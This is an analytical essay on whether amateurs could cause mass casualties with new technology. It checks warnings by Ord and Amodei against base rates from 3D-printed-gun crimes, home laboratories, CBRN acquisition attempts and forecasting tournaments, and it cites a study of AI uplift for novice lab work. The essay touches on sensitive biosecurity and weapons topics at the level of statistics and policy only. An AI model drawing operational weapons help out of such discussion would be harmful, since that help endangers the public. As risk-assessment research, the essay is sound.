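# Using crime with 3D-printed guns and home laboratories to check claims that amateurs could cause mass harm

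## Claims that one person could cause mass harm, and how past cases test them

A common claim in debates about new technology is that tools once limited to states and trained specialists are becoming so cheap and easy to use that an untrained person acting alone could kill hundreds of people or more. Nobody can measure how often people misuse a technology that barely exists yet, so the discussion tends to rest on what seems possible. But amateurs have had access to some dangerous technologies for years. Designs for 3D-printed guns have circulated online since 2013, and people have made drugs, explosives and toxins at home for much longer. How often these amateurs tried to kill people, and how often they succeeded, is evidence about what others might do with more powerful tools.

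An amateur here is one person, or a group of up to five, with no professional training in the relevant work and no backing from a state or large organisation. Mass harm means at least 100 deaths from one act.

### Two versions of the claim

The philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote *The Precipice*, a book on threats to humanity's survival, made the biological version of the claim in a 2020 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*. Ord said that techniques that once took a Nobel-winning scientist come within reach of students a few years later. For two recent methods of altering genes, the delay was about one year. Ord welcomed most of this, but warned that it makes the pool of capable people thousands or millions of times larger, which raises the chance that someone in it is "omnicidal", meaning that they want to kill everyone. Ord put the risk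 of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in 30 from engineered pandemics and one in 10,000 from natural ones, and guessed that small omnicidal groups contribute more to the engineered risk than states' weapons programmes do.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from early 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that large-scale destruction takes both motive and ability, and that few people today have both. He writes that someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a great deal to lose, while the disturbed loner who wants to kill lacks the skill. AI could break that pattern, he says, because "renting a powerful AI gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people". He expects that if many such people have an easy way to kill millions, "sooner or later one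 of them will do it".

The difference between Ord's and Amodei's arguments matters for any estimate of the danger. Ord argues mainly that as more people become capable of mass harm, it becomes more likely that one of them will have the rare motive to cause it. Amodei's argument is about which people become capable. If they are angrier or less stable than the specialists who already had the ability, the danger grows faster than the number of capable people.

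The philosopher David Thorstad thinks Ord's case is missing an argument. Ord's main example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995. In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (2023), Thorstad writes that the example shows at most that some groups have the motive, and he disputes even that the cult wanted to destroy humanity. He thinks Ord needed to argue that cheaper biotechnology will give such groups the means. Thorstad also cites work by Catherine Jefferson and colleagues, who expected any real bioterrorist attack to be crude and to kill far fewer people than the usual scenarios assume. A reader of Thorstad's post replied that Ord was writing about the whole period to 2100, and that nobody can have empirical evidence about the amateur biology of 2085. That objection is fair, and it means that past evidence is a much better check on the claim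 about the next few years than on the claim about the end of the century.

### Why there is so little terrorism

David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, said in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that the first thing people should ask about terrorism is "why there is so little of it". Manheim's short answer was that most people do not want to commit it ("They're busy"), and the few who do rarely have deep expertise as well.

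Bruce Schneier's *Why Aren't There More Terrorist Attacks?* (2010), written after a car bomb failed to go off in Times Square that year, gives three explanations for why attacks are rare. Schneier, a security writer, argued that attacks are harder to carry out than films suggest, that terrorists are few, and that small attacks no longer impress the supporters an organisation like al-Qaeda needs. He conceded that difficulty does little to explain why loners don't attack more often, since someone who works alone and is willing to die can do a lot of damage with a few days of planning.

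That concession makes the simplest attacks informative. Driving a car into a crowd takes almost no skill, so if such attacks are rare, lack of ability cannot be the reason. Brian Michael Jenkins, a terrorism specialist, tried to quantify this in RAND's *Why Aren't There More Terrorist Attacks Like the One in London?* (2017). From opinion polls in which 5% of American Muslims expressed a favourable view of violent jihadists, he estimated that roughly 60,000 adult men held such a view. In the nearly 16 years after the attacks of September 2001, 25 homegrown jihadists carried out attacks in the United States, about one for every 2,400 of those men over the whole period, or one for every 38,000 a year. Their attacks killed fewer than 100 people in total, so none reached the threshold for mass harm.

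The figure of 60,000 is uncertain because, as Jenkins pointed out, a favourable answer to a pollster doesn't show an intention to kill. If fewer people were seriously hostile, the rate would be higher. Police also stopped more than three-quarters of known plots. Counting those as attempts would raise the rate about fourfold, to roughly one in 10,000 a year, although some of the plots would have failed or been abandoned anyway. Even that rate is low for a group that Jenkins selected for its sympathies and that could easily get cars, knives and guns.

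Trained biologists, by contrast, have ample ability but show little sign of motive. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, Transformer noted, yet the deadliest biological attack in modern US history remains the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people.

Ord and Amodei both accept part of this. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord agreed that the lack of disasters is some evidence of how rarely anyone wants to cause one. But Ord added that if a hundred times as many people gain an ability as have ever had it, the track record "tells you very little" about what happens next. Amodei said the best objection to the whole argument is that violent people may not use the tools, because a biological attack might infect the attacker, does not fit the military fantasies that many killers have, and could take months of patience.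 Amodei considered this "very flimsy protection", partly because motives shift. Serial killers were common in the 1970s and 1980s and mass shooters later, apparently because of imitation rather than any change in technology. If that is right, a rate from one decade may not hold in the next, which weakens any use of old figures to reassure or alarm people.

### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is how often something has happened in a defined group of cases, called the reference class, over a defined period. Suppose 500 bicycles stand outside a railway station every day and thieves took ten of them last year. The base rate of theft is 2% per bicycle per year, and a commuter who knows nothing else should expect about that risk. If 250 of the bicycles had heavy locks and thieves took only one of those, 0.4% is a better estimate for a commuter with a heavy lock. Both rates are correct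 for their own reference classes. The best class to use is the one that most resembles the case in hand while still being broad enough to contain cases to count.

Estimates of how often Americans use a dangerous tool to hurt people can differ by orders of magnitude depending on which crimes are counted. In many recent years the United States had fewer than 25 terrorist attacks, according to START, the research consortium that compiles the Global Terrorism Database, compared with about 13,000 homicides and 360,000 robberies a year. For claims about amateurs and new technology, printed guns and home laboratories are two possible reference classes, and how closely each resembles the feared case is a separate question.

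### Printed guns and home laboratories

A printed gun is a firearm whose main parts come from a 3D printer, often combined with metal or commercial parts. It is one kind of privately made firearm, a gun made by someone other than a licensed manufacturer, which the press calls a "ghost gun". The history begins in May 2013, when Cody Wilson, founder of the group Defense Distributed, published the design of the Liberator, a single-shot pistol made almost wholly of plastic. Police forces that tested it judged it dangerous to the shooter as well as the target. Designers have since moved away from all-plastic guns. In *Investigating the availability of 3D-printed firearm designs on the clear web*, Schaufelbühl, Szwed and colleagues (2023) distinguished three types: fully printed guns, hybrids that add essential non-printed parts (the best known, the FGC-9, appeared in 2020), and guns in which a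 printed frame holds the components of a conventional firearm. Reliability, cost and the skill required all rise from all-plastic guns to those with printed frames. Of the more than 2,100 entries the researchers logged up to April 2023, about 1,540 were for guns with printed frames and only 270 were for fully printed guns. These are counts of files, many of them cosmetic variations on one another, and they don't measure how many guns people have made or fired.

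A home laboratory is a place outside any licensed institution, usually a home, where someone does chemical or biological work. The activities this covers have little else in common. People who make illegal drugs want money, and causing mass death would hurt their business. People who make explosives include would-be attackers, but also curious teenagers and hobbyists. Toxin cases are fewer and more often involve an intended victim. Hobby biology is mostly legal and sociable, and Thorstad cites researchers who complain of alarmist headlines about it. Together, these groups provide evidence about how many people take up such technical work without an institution behind them, and how many of those use it to harm others.

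### The expected number of events

To compare a warning with a record, both have to be in the same units. The natural unit is an expected count, the average number of events that a claim predicts for a given period. Four factors give it:

**expected events per year = people × share able × yearly attempts per able person × share of attempts that cause mass harm**

An attempt is a case in which someone went beyond talk and took a practical step towards making or using a weapon. In an invented example, 1% of a country's 10 million people, or 100,000, are able to make some weapon. If there is one attempt per million able people per year, there are 0.1 attempts a year in that country. If one attempt in ten causes mass harm, there are 0.01 such events a year, or one a century on average.

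The formula also shows how Ord's argument differs from Amodei's. Suppose a new tool raises the share of people able to cause mass harm from 1% to 10%. The expected count rises tenfold if the 900,000 newcomers make attempts as often as the original 100,000, and about ninetyfold if they make attempts ten times as often.

| | Able people | Attempts per year | Mass-harm events per year |
|---|---|---|---|
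| Starting point | 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Ten times as many able, same motives | 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Ten times as many able, newcomers attempt ten times as often | 1,000,000 | 9.1 | 0.91 |

The table keeps the success rate at one in ten throughout, which is probably too high for people who have only just become able, since they would fail more often. The attempt rate has to be a rate among able people, because multiplying the share of people who are able by the share who are murderous gives the right answer only if the two traits are unrelated. Amodei's central claim is that they are related now and may stop being so. He adds in a footnote that if an attack demands high ability, those who succeed will have high ability, whatever the pattern among people who would have liked to try. The fact that many terrorists are fairly well educated therefore doesn't show that skill and malice go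 together.

Risk analysts commonly use shorter versions of the four-factor formula. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, multiply the attempt rate, the success rate and the severity of catastrophic terrorism, and judge whether each factor is likely to rise but not by how much. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) multiplies attacks per year, the chance of success and the harm per success. It divides success into stages, each with its own probability given that the earlier ones succeeded. Five stages that each succeed 60% of the time, for example, give an overall success rate of about 8%. For biological attacks, the paper addresses only the chance of success and assigns no number to the attacks per year. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, separates people, ability and yearly attempts much as the four-factor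 formula does.

Leaving out the attempt rate, or guessing it, can determine a model's result. In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, the physician John Sotos (2017) built a model with only two quantities, the number of people who control a means of ending civilisation and the yearly chance that each of them triggers it. As a stand-in for the first, he counted the scientists who had published at least five papers on genetic techniques in eight years, about 180,000 people. If each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of acting, the model would give 0.18 catastrophes a year, or one every five or six years. At one in a billion, it would give one in some 5,600 years. The publication count gives no evidence about which chance is closer to the truth. The model also assumes that the weapon never fails, so it combines ability, attempt and success into a single number that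 nobody has observed. Separating these factors helps because amateurs' past behaviour is direct evidence about some of them. Court cases and police records contain information on how often people with a workshop or a laboratory try to hurt someone, and on how such attempts turn out.

### Turning "could" into a claim that can fail

Many warnings can't be checked against past cases because they say only that an amateur "could" cause mass harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that in 2025 several AI developers added safeguards to new models after they "could not exclude the possibility" that the models might help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. That is a sensible reason for caution, since a company has to decide about safeguards before anything has happened. But it can't be tested as a prediction, because it is consistent with both ten years without an attack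 and ten attacks. To refute it, someone would have to prove that such help is impossible. A warning that an attack will happen "sooner or later" can't be refuted either, because it sets no deadline.

A forecast can be tested if it specifies who will act, what harm will result, where, and by when. It also needs a likelihood, or one quiet period will settle nothing. Public forecasts often specify only some of these. In December 2008 a commission set up by the US Congress warned that a terrorist attack with a weapon of mass destruction was "more likely than not" somewhere in the world by the end of 2013, "unless the world community acts decisively". A later progress report, the Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism's *The Clock Is Ticking*, repeated the sentence. The forecast gives a place, a date and a likelihood. If attacks occur independently, better-than-even odds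 over five years imply more than 0.14 attacks a year. But the "unless" condition means the forecast cannot be proved wrong, since after a quiet five years its defenders can say that the world acted. The forecast also does not specify a death toll. The Arms Control Association reported that one of the commission's own members, Henry Sokolski, criticised the prediction. The Cato Institute's *predicting alarmism* criticised the commission's report for never explaining, in more than 100 pages, where the likelihood came from.

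The astronomer Martin Rees bet that a single case of "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties within a six-month period beginning before the end of 2020, and in 2017 the psychologist Steven Pinker took the bet for $400. The terms named the health agencies whose casualty figures would count, according to Ostertag in *All We Have Is Each Other*. Pinker's reasoning was close to the four-factor formula. He argued that few people are eager for senseless destruction, and that only a fraction of them have the skill and discipline to engineer a pathogen. Covid-19 easily passed the casualty threshold, but the two men could not settle the bet. It was still open in June 2021, Rees (2021) explained in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*, because nobody could rule out a leak from a laboratory in Wuhan. The terms fixed the harm and the deadline but depended on a cause that investigators might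 never establish. They also didn't specify who had to act, so a leak from a state institute could have won the bet for Rees without providing any evidence about amateurs.

More recent work is worded more precisely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 specialists and 22 experienced forecasters to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The question specifies the harm and the date exactly, but "human-caused" still includes epidemics caused by states and professional laboratories.

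Amodei's warning could be tested as a prediction that, between the start of 2027 and the end of 2031, a person or group of up to five without professional training in biology will kill at least 100 people in one act with a biological agent, somewhere in the world. A worldwide rate of 0.01 such events a year would imply about a 5% chance of this happening, and a rate of 0.91 a year would imply about 99%. Five years without such an event would therefore be strong evidence against only the higher rate. The prediction leaves out whether the attacker used AI, because that could be as hard to establish as the origin of Covid-19.

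Definitions this strict exclude cases that people usually cite. Amodei's essay mentions Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher he describes as the apparent sender of the anthrax letters, and Aum Shinrikyo, whose subway attack killed 14. Ivins was a professional, Aum Shinrikyo was a large organisation with trained scientists, and neither attack killed close to 100 people. Both cases are still relevant to what skilled people have managed.

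Ord and Amodei worry about millions of deaths or human extinction, which is far above the threshold of 100 deaths. The threshold is still useful to them because any attack that kills a million people also meets it, so such attacks cannot be more frequent than attacks that kill at least 100. But a low rate of events does not by itself mean low expected harm. Rees's standing reply to Pinker is that rare, extreme pandemics account for most pandemic deaths, and one event in a century that killed ten million people would average 100,000 deaths a year.

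## Choosing past cases that are similar enough

The rates in the expected-count formula have to come from a set of past cases, and different sets give different rates. For example, a biology student who buys second-hand laboratory equipment and posts hateful messages online belongs to two groups. Hardly any biology students ever hurt anyone, but a few of the people who post such messages do, and it isn't obvious which group's rate to use.

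Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) explained that an event's probability can change depending on how people classify it. He argued that every theory of probability that gives real guidance about what to believe faces some version of this problem, not only theories that define probability as a frequency. Part of his answer was that a probability is always relative to a description, so there is no single true probability that the student turns violent. But he conceded that this doesn't solve the practical problem, because someone who has to act must still decide which description to use.

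Data can sometimes show which past cases are similar enough. An insurer, for example, can try several ways of grouping its customers and keep the one that best predicts next year's claims. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, argue that making many predictions at once eases the problem of choosing a group, although statistics alone can't solve it for a single case. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* points out that analysts have data on how often cyberattacks happen, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. They have none of these data for sophisticated biological attacks, so they can't test an estimate against outcomes as the insurer can.

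No amateur is known to have caused an epidemic with an agent they had made, so the class of cases closest to the feared one is empty. Any usable class has to be broader and include cases that differ from the feared one in ways that might matter.

### Five tests of similarity

One way to judge whether a class of past cases is similar enough is to compare the obstacles those amateurs faced with the ones an amateur trying to cause mass harm would face. Five factors are worth checking: whether instructions are public, whether the equipment is cheap, how much hands-on skill the work takes, how great the risk of arrest is, and whether there is an easier way to achieve the same end.

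Printed guns are a good comparison on instructions and equipment, because designers publish complete plans for free and the printers are ordinary consumer goods. *The emergence of 3D-printed firearms* (Schaufelbühl, Florquin and colleagues, 2024) covers 186 cases, mostly from public reports, in which 106 printers were mentioned. About half of the printers were from a single range of hobby machines, and most of the models the researchers identified cost less than €600.

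Biology demands much more hands-on skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from the summer of 2025 in which 153 novices had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to attempt tasks that together model how scientists make a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half could use the ordinary internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models of the time. Only 6.6% of the internet group and 5.2% of the AI group completed the three core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Many more succeeded at individual tasks, such as cell culture, which 55% of the internet group and 69% of the AI group completed. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

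These novices had some advantages over an amateur at home, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and nobody risked arrest. But a determined amateur could spend more than eight weeks, and AI models have improved a great deal since mid-2025.

| | Public instructions | Cheap equipment | Hands-on skill needed | Risk of arrest | Easier means to the same end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Feared case: contagious agent** | Partly | Partly | High | Uncertain | Yes, unless the aim is millions of deaths |
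| Printed guns | Yes | Yes | Low to medium | Depends on the country | Yes, where guns are easy to buy |
| Drug labs | Yes | Mostly | Medium | High | Partly, since dealers can buy drugs instead |
| Homemade explosives | Yes | Yes | Medium | High | Yes, guns and vehicles |
| Toxins | Partly | Mostly | Medium | High | Yes, guns and knives |
| Hobby biology | Yes | Partly | Medium to high | Low | No harmful aim |

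These ratings are rough judgements, and each row covers a wide range of activities. No class matches the feared case on all five tests. Hobby biology involves the most similar work, but hobbyists have no harmful aim. Toxins and explosives attract some people who want to kill and who could have used a gun or a vehicle instead.

The kind of person matters as well as the task. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) separates lone actors from organised groups and insiders. Lone actors gain information from AI but still lack expertise and practice, while groups can pool skills and facilities, and insiders can get around controls. A set of past cases that mixes all three will overstate what amateurs can do.

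### What each class measures

Many people make drugs or print guns, and many of them want the product enough to risk prison. Their record is therefore the best available evidence of how often motivated amateurs with instructions finish a physical task. It provides much less evidence about how many capable people want to kill.

Drug makers also have advantages that someone building a biological weapon would lack. They can repeat one process for years, learn from others in the trade and hear from customers whether the product works. They also earn money, which gives them a reason to keep going. Righetti estimated that of the people who would spend one month trying to make a biological weapon, about 32% would continue for three months and 8% (range 2% to 30%) for a year. If drug makers persist longer than that, their success rate will overstate a would-be bioterrorist's chances.

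Toxin and pathogen cases are closer to the feared harm, but there are few of them. If a class contains three cases and one is found to be a hoax, the rate falls by a third. There are more explosives cases, but they are evidence about murderous intent only where would-be attackers can be told apart from hobbyists in the records. Hobby biology instead gives the number of people who learn laboratory techniques outside an institution and could in principle misuse them.

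Drug labs and printed guns can therefore inform the formula's figure for the share of people who are able, and toxin cases can inform the attempt rate. But even specialists disagree about how many people are able. Olvera, in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, asked two experts to estimate how many Americans have the resources to misuse viral genomes. Matt Sharkey of RAND estimated 6,000 to 10,000 people in universities, and up to three times as many with the private sector included. Michael Montague, of the Quantum Biology Institute and the Archimedes Network, started with a larger pool but ended with 40 to 70. They disagreed mainly about how hard one laboratory step is and whether colleagues would notice unauthorised work. Both counted people with scientific training, so neither estimate shows how many amateurs could do it.

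### Substitution

A low count can mean that something is difficult, or that people are choosing an easier way to get what they want, which is called substitution. Americans who want a gun can usually buy one that is more reliable than anything they could print. If few of them print guns, we can infer little from that about how hard printing is.

One way to test this is to compare countries. If substitution keeps the American number down, countries where guns are harder to buy should have more printed-gun cases per person. The table gives the cases that Schaufelbühl and colleagues found between 2014 and August 2023. The rates are for the whole period, not per year.

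| | Reported cases | Cases per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 70 | 0.02 |
| Canada | 40 | 0.10 |
| Australia | 15 | 0.06 |
| New Zealand | about 2 | 0.04 |
| Great Britain | 10 | about 0.015 |

The first four countries fit the prediction. Canada's rate is about five times the American rate, Australia's three times and New Zealand's twice. Schaufelbühl and colleagues suggest that strict controls on ordinary guns create a need for alternatives, and they give Australia as an example.

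Europe's rates don't fit well with substitution as the whole explanation, because they should then be closer to Australia's. Great Britain has some of the strictest gun laws in the world, but its rate is slightly below that of the United States. Most other European countries have rates below 0.01.

The researchers' search method could have produced both patterns. They searched news sites, police announcements and social media, mainly in English, German, Spanish and French, and they think the police probably disclose only a fraction of cases. About half of the North American cases came from official sources, compared with roughly a third of the European ones, so Europe's rate may be low partly because its police forces publish less.

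Comparing only the English-speaking countries removes the language problem, but news coverage and laws still differ. A printed gun is probably bigger news in Australia than in the United States, where police seize guns every day. Except for buybacks, the researchers counted only events that involved illegal activity. In much of the United States an adult may legally make a gun for personal use, so an act that is a crime in Sydney could leave no record in Ohio. Both differences would raise Australia's rate relative to America's even if people in the two countries printed guns equally often.

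Some of the case counts are also very small. New Zealand's rate appears to be based on two cases, so one more would have raised it by half. Iceland also had two, which gave it such a high rate that the researchers capped the colour scale on their map to keep other countries comparable.

The types of gun are better evidence for substitution, because publicity affects how many cases become public more than it affects which types police find. Most guns with printed frames turned up in the United States, where the other parts are easy to buy. In Europe and Oceania, where the law generally controls more of those parts, most printed guns were hybrids that don't need them. People seem to print whatever is hard to buy locally. Anti-government forces have also reportedly used printed guns in Myanmar's civil war, where the need is great and ordinary supplies are limited, but they belong to organised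 groups and aren't amateurs in the sense used here.

The American rate of crime with printed guns already includes the effect of substitution, so it can be used to forecast how many Americans will use printed guns in crimes next year, as long as ordinary guns stay easy to buy. But it is nearly useless for estimating how many Americans could make a gun if they had no other source.

### Why most attackers would not choose a pathogen

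The biosecurity professionals whom Olvera interviewed, some with decades of laboratory experience, similarly argue that biological attacks are rare partly because the weapons are hard to make and partly because they are bad weapons. An attacker can't time or aim a virus, and would struggle to hide a vaccination programme for their own side. For almost any practical goal, a gun, a bomb or a cyberattack is cheaper, quicker and more predictable.

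The behaviour of terrorist groups mostly fits this argument. Righetti notes that Al-Qaeda and Islamic State directed their scientists towards chemical weapons and anthrax, neither of which spreads from person to person. Al-Qaeda's leaders also hesitated over the plan for the September 2001 attacks because of its scale and complexity.

If attackers mostly avoid pathogens because other weapons suit them better, then making pathogens somewhat easier to produce won't change much unless pathogens become more attractive than the alternatives. Olvera argues that AI may not make them so, because it also makes bombs, chemical weapons and cyberattacks easier. This is a reason to expect fewer attempts than the number of people able to make them would suggest.

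However, the argument doesn't cover the people Ord worries about most. Someone who wants to kill everyone can't do it with a rifle and has no group to protect. Righetti also points out that loners have fewer allies whom an epidemic might hurt, and that a new method may appeal to someone who wants attention. Most violent people don't want to kill everyone, so substitution should reduce the number of attempts considerably. It's unclear how much it reduces the chance of the worst attacks, because those depend on the few people who wouldn't settle for another weapon.

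### Where the comparison with guns breaks down

A gun can hurt only people within range, and the shooter has to fire again for each new victim. Killing 100 people with guns in one attack is extremely difficult, whether the guns are printed or bought. A contagious agent spreads by itself, so a single release could kill thousands or millions. That nobody has caused mass harm with a printed gun is therefore almost no evidence about how many people an amateur could kill with a pathogen.

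This difference also affects which people matter. No single maker of printed guns causes much of the total harm, so typical makers are a good guide to the total. With a contagious agent, one unusually capable and determined person could cause nearly all the harm, and an average success rate across thousands of amateurs is weak evidence about that person.

In other respects, gun cases overstate how dangerous amateurs would be with biology. Someone who prints a gun can test it, replace the part that broke and try again, and even a bad gun may fire once. An agent that fails to spread causes no epidemic, and its maker can't safely test beforehand whether it will spread. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues also suggests that most novices fail at long biological procedures, at least within eight weeks. With tools held constant, the share of motivated amateurs who finish a working gun is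 probably an upper limit on the share who could finish a working pathogen.

### How much the choice changes the answer

Righetti needed to estimate how many people per million, in a given year, would spend at least a month seriously trying to cause an epidemic. No record contains this number, and estimates from several reference classes and a survey differed widely. The last column of the table applies each rate to 20 million people, roughly the number of science and engineering graduates in Righetti's model.

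| Basis of the estimate | Attempts per million people per year | Attempts per year among 20 million people |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of experts and forecasters | 0.1 | 2 |
| Past attempts to get biological agents | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| Plots against US presidents | 0.0025 | 0.05 |
| Extreme beliefs | 0.0005 | 0.01 |

The highest rate implies two attempts a year, and the lowest implies one a century. Most of these attempts would presumably fail.

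The second row comes from a database of attempts to get chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Righetti found 13 cases since 1993 that involved biological agents other than toxins, and assumed that about half of the people had a degree. Dividing that half by 21 million graduates over 30 years gives roughly one case per 100 million person-years, where a person-year is one person observed for one year. But people who seek a biological agent may not want to cause an epidemic. Rose Hadshar, a researcher who helped Righetti, reviewed organisations that had pursued CBRN weapons and judged which of them might have chosen a pandemic agent if they could. She considered Aum Shinrikyo a strong candidate and six others possible, including al-Qaeda and Islamic State. Those three are large organisations, so their choices are poor evidence about amateurs.

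Plots against presidents have less to do with biology, but like a biological attack they take planning and carry a high risk of death or prison. Righetti gives two different rates for these plots. The main table gives 32 plots per 400 million person-years, or about 0.1 per million, while the appendix gives one plot per 400 million person-years, or 0.0025 per million. The appendix is right, because the 32 plots were spread over some 14 billion person-years (about 175 million adults over nearly 80 years). The main table's rate is therefore about 32 times too high. Correcting it lowers the estimate of attempts based on presidential plots from several times the estimate based on the CBRN cases to a quarter of it.

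For the belief-based estimate, Righetti started with the roughly 0.05% to 0.5% of American adults who hold apocalyptic, misanthropic or radical environmentalist views that might justify an epidemic. Only a small part of that group would support violence, and surveys and crime figures for other extremists suggested that between one in 6,000 and one in 600,000 violent extremists act each year. Righetti then guessed that 10% to 50% of those who act would try to cause a pandemic. The final rate could plausibly be more than ten times higher or lower. Righetti considers it an underestimate because it leaves out people who kill without an ideology. He treats the survey's estimate as too high because some answers implied that one person in a thousand would make an attempt each year.

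Airline pilots are worth including because most of them already have the means to kill more than 100 people. Righetti cites six murder-suicide attempts by commercial pilots between 1970 and 2024, in a profession of about 333,000, or one per 3 million pilot-years. That is more than 30 times the CBRN rate. But crashing a plane takes minutes rather than months, and Righetti thinks trying to cause an epidemic is at least ten times rarer. Airlines also screen their pilots and usually put two in the cockpit, so the rate doesn't depend on motive alone.

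Righetti's estimates vary almost as much as the rates for the different reference classes. The main text gives 0.03 attempts per million science graduates per year, while the appendix gives one per billion, which is 30 times lower.

Groups of forecasters ran into the same difficulty in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The tournament brought together 89 superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting short-term events, and 80 experts, including 14 specialists in biological risk. According to Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, they disagreed about whether the base rate should include only confirmed, successful uses of biological weapons, or also attempted or suspected uses, or even cases in which someone might have used such a weapon if they could have got one. They also disagreed about how far back to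 look.

Most forecasters counted only past events that would have met the terms of the question, so their base rate for attacks by non-state groups was zero. Even so, the median superforecaster expected one non-state biological attack with more than 1,000 deaths by 2050, and the median biorisk expert expected two, which is about 0.04 and 0.07 a year over 28 years. Many forecasters thought, as Olvera's interviewees did, that biological weapons have little strategic value, but most teams expected technology to make them accessible to more people.

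The two groups were furthest apart on events with no precedent. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that a natural pathogen would kill at least a tenth of humanity was 1%, and the biorisk experts' was 0.85%. For an engineered pathogen, the medians were 0.8% and 3%. For human extinction from an engineered pathogen, they were 0.01% and 1%, a hundredfold difference. Only seven biorisk experts completed the final survey. They were probably more worried than biosecurity specialists in general, because the organisers recruited partly through organisations that work on existential risk.

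Forecasters still had to use a lot of judgement when a base rate was based on real cases. Teams most commonly put the historical chance of a natural pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity at 0.3% to 0.35% a year, which implies a 20% to 24% chance by 2100. The final median forecasts were only about 4% for superforecasters and 8% for biorisk experts, because most forecasters thought the historical rate was too high given modern medicine.

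The forecasters' later record doesn't show which group to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the superforecasters and experts did about equally well on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025.

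## Counting crimes with 3D-printed guns

Schaufelbühl and colleagues found no usable national or international database of crimes with printed guns, so they built their own from public reports. At least one other researcher has done the same. American police statistics show much larger numbers, but most count all privately made firearms together, so quoting them as figures for printed guns overstates the problem many times over.

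### Public reports from around the world

Schaufelbühl and colleagues collected 186 cases between February 2021 and August 2023. The earliest case was from Japan in 2014. Newspapers supplied 46% of the cases, official sources and experts 43%, and blogs and social networks 11%.

| Type of case | Cases | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Seizure | 164 | Police found printed guns, parts or equipment, and nobody reported a shot |
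| Discharge | 8 | Someone fired a gun, deliberately or by accident, with or without injury |
| Sale offer | 4 | All in Europe, and all for the FGC-9 |
| Buyback | 3 | All in the United States |
| Other | 7 | Four from war zones, one paramilitary display, one journalist's experiment and one conviction for possessing files |

One case can involve several guns. Reports mentioned one printed gun in about a third of the seizures and at least two in another third. Fewer than ten seizures involved more than ten guns, and for almost 30 the reports were too vague to tell how many there were. A case also isn't evidence that anyone meant to hurt people. For example, one participant in an American buyback boasted online of receiving $21,000 in gift cards for printed items that had cost about $50 in materials.

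The eight discharges are the most relevant cases for estimating harm. Two involved conventional guns fitted with printed conversion devices, small parts that make a semi-automatic gun fire continuously. Two involved pistols with printed frames, and one involved an FGC-9. In the other three, there were signs that the gun was printed, but no details. A conventional gun with a printed accessory isn't a printed gun in the sense used here, so the study contains between three and six discharges of printed guns in almost ten years. Schaufelbühl and colleagues could not tell whether police were keeping some shootings out of the news or people had fired these guns very rarely.

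Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, keeps a separate database, which also relies mainly on media reports. In *3D-Printed Firearms and Terrorism*, Dass (2024) counted 165 cases from 2013 to March 2024. A case is any report of an arrest, a raid or the discovery of a printed gun or component. The count includes weapons from the war in Myanmar and some people who had only the design files. About 15% of the cases, or roughly 25, had links to terrorism. Twenty of these involved the far right, and the person fired the gun in only one of them, because police intervened first in the other 19.

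*Gen-Zs and Ghost Guns* (Dass, 2025) reports that the database had 325 cases by August 2025. Some of the 160 cases added over the previous 17 months may have happened earlier, because the database was still incomplete in 2024. The article is mostly about 80 cases since 2018 that involved people aged 24 or under. Nineteen of these had links to terrorism. Someone fired a gun in eight of the 80, and most of those shootings were accidental or unplanned. Some of the eight may also be among the eight discharges that Schaufelbühl and colleagues found, so adding the two figures could count some cases twice.

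A few of the young people wanted to kill many others. A 20-year-old from Liverpool planned to kill more than 50 people and had a printer and designs for the FGC-9, though it was unclear whether he had started to make one. A teenager in Edinburgh plotted a shooting at his school when he was 15 and intended to print the guns. Neither fired a printed gun. These two are closer to the feared kind of attacker than almost anyone else in the record, because both were amateurs who planned to kill many people and had a way to make the weapon at home.

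### American police figures

The US Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) receives reports from police forces about guns they recover in criminal investigations. ATF's *Privately Made Firearms* gives a total of 92,702 suspected privately made firearms for 2017 to 2023. The yearly number rose from 1,629 in 2017 to 27,490 in 2023.

Nobody knows how many of these were printed. The privately made guns that police first noticed were typically pistols assembled from commercial kits. ATF says police increasingly come across printed ones, but it improved its system for recording them only in August 2024, after the period the figures cover. The total also includes 11,088 conversion devices from 2019 to 2023, which can't fire anything by themselves.

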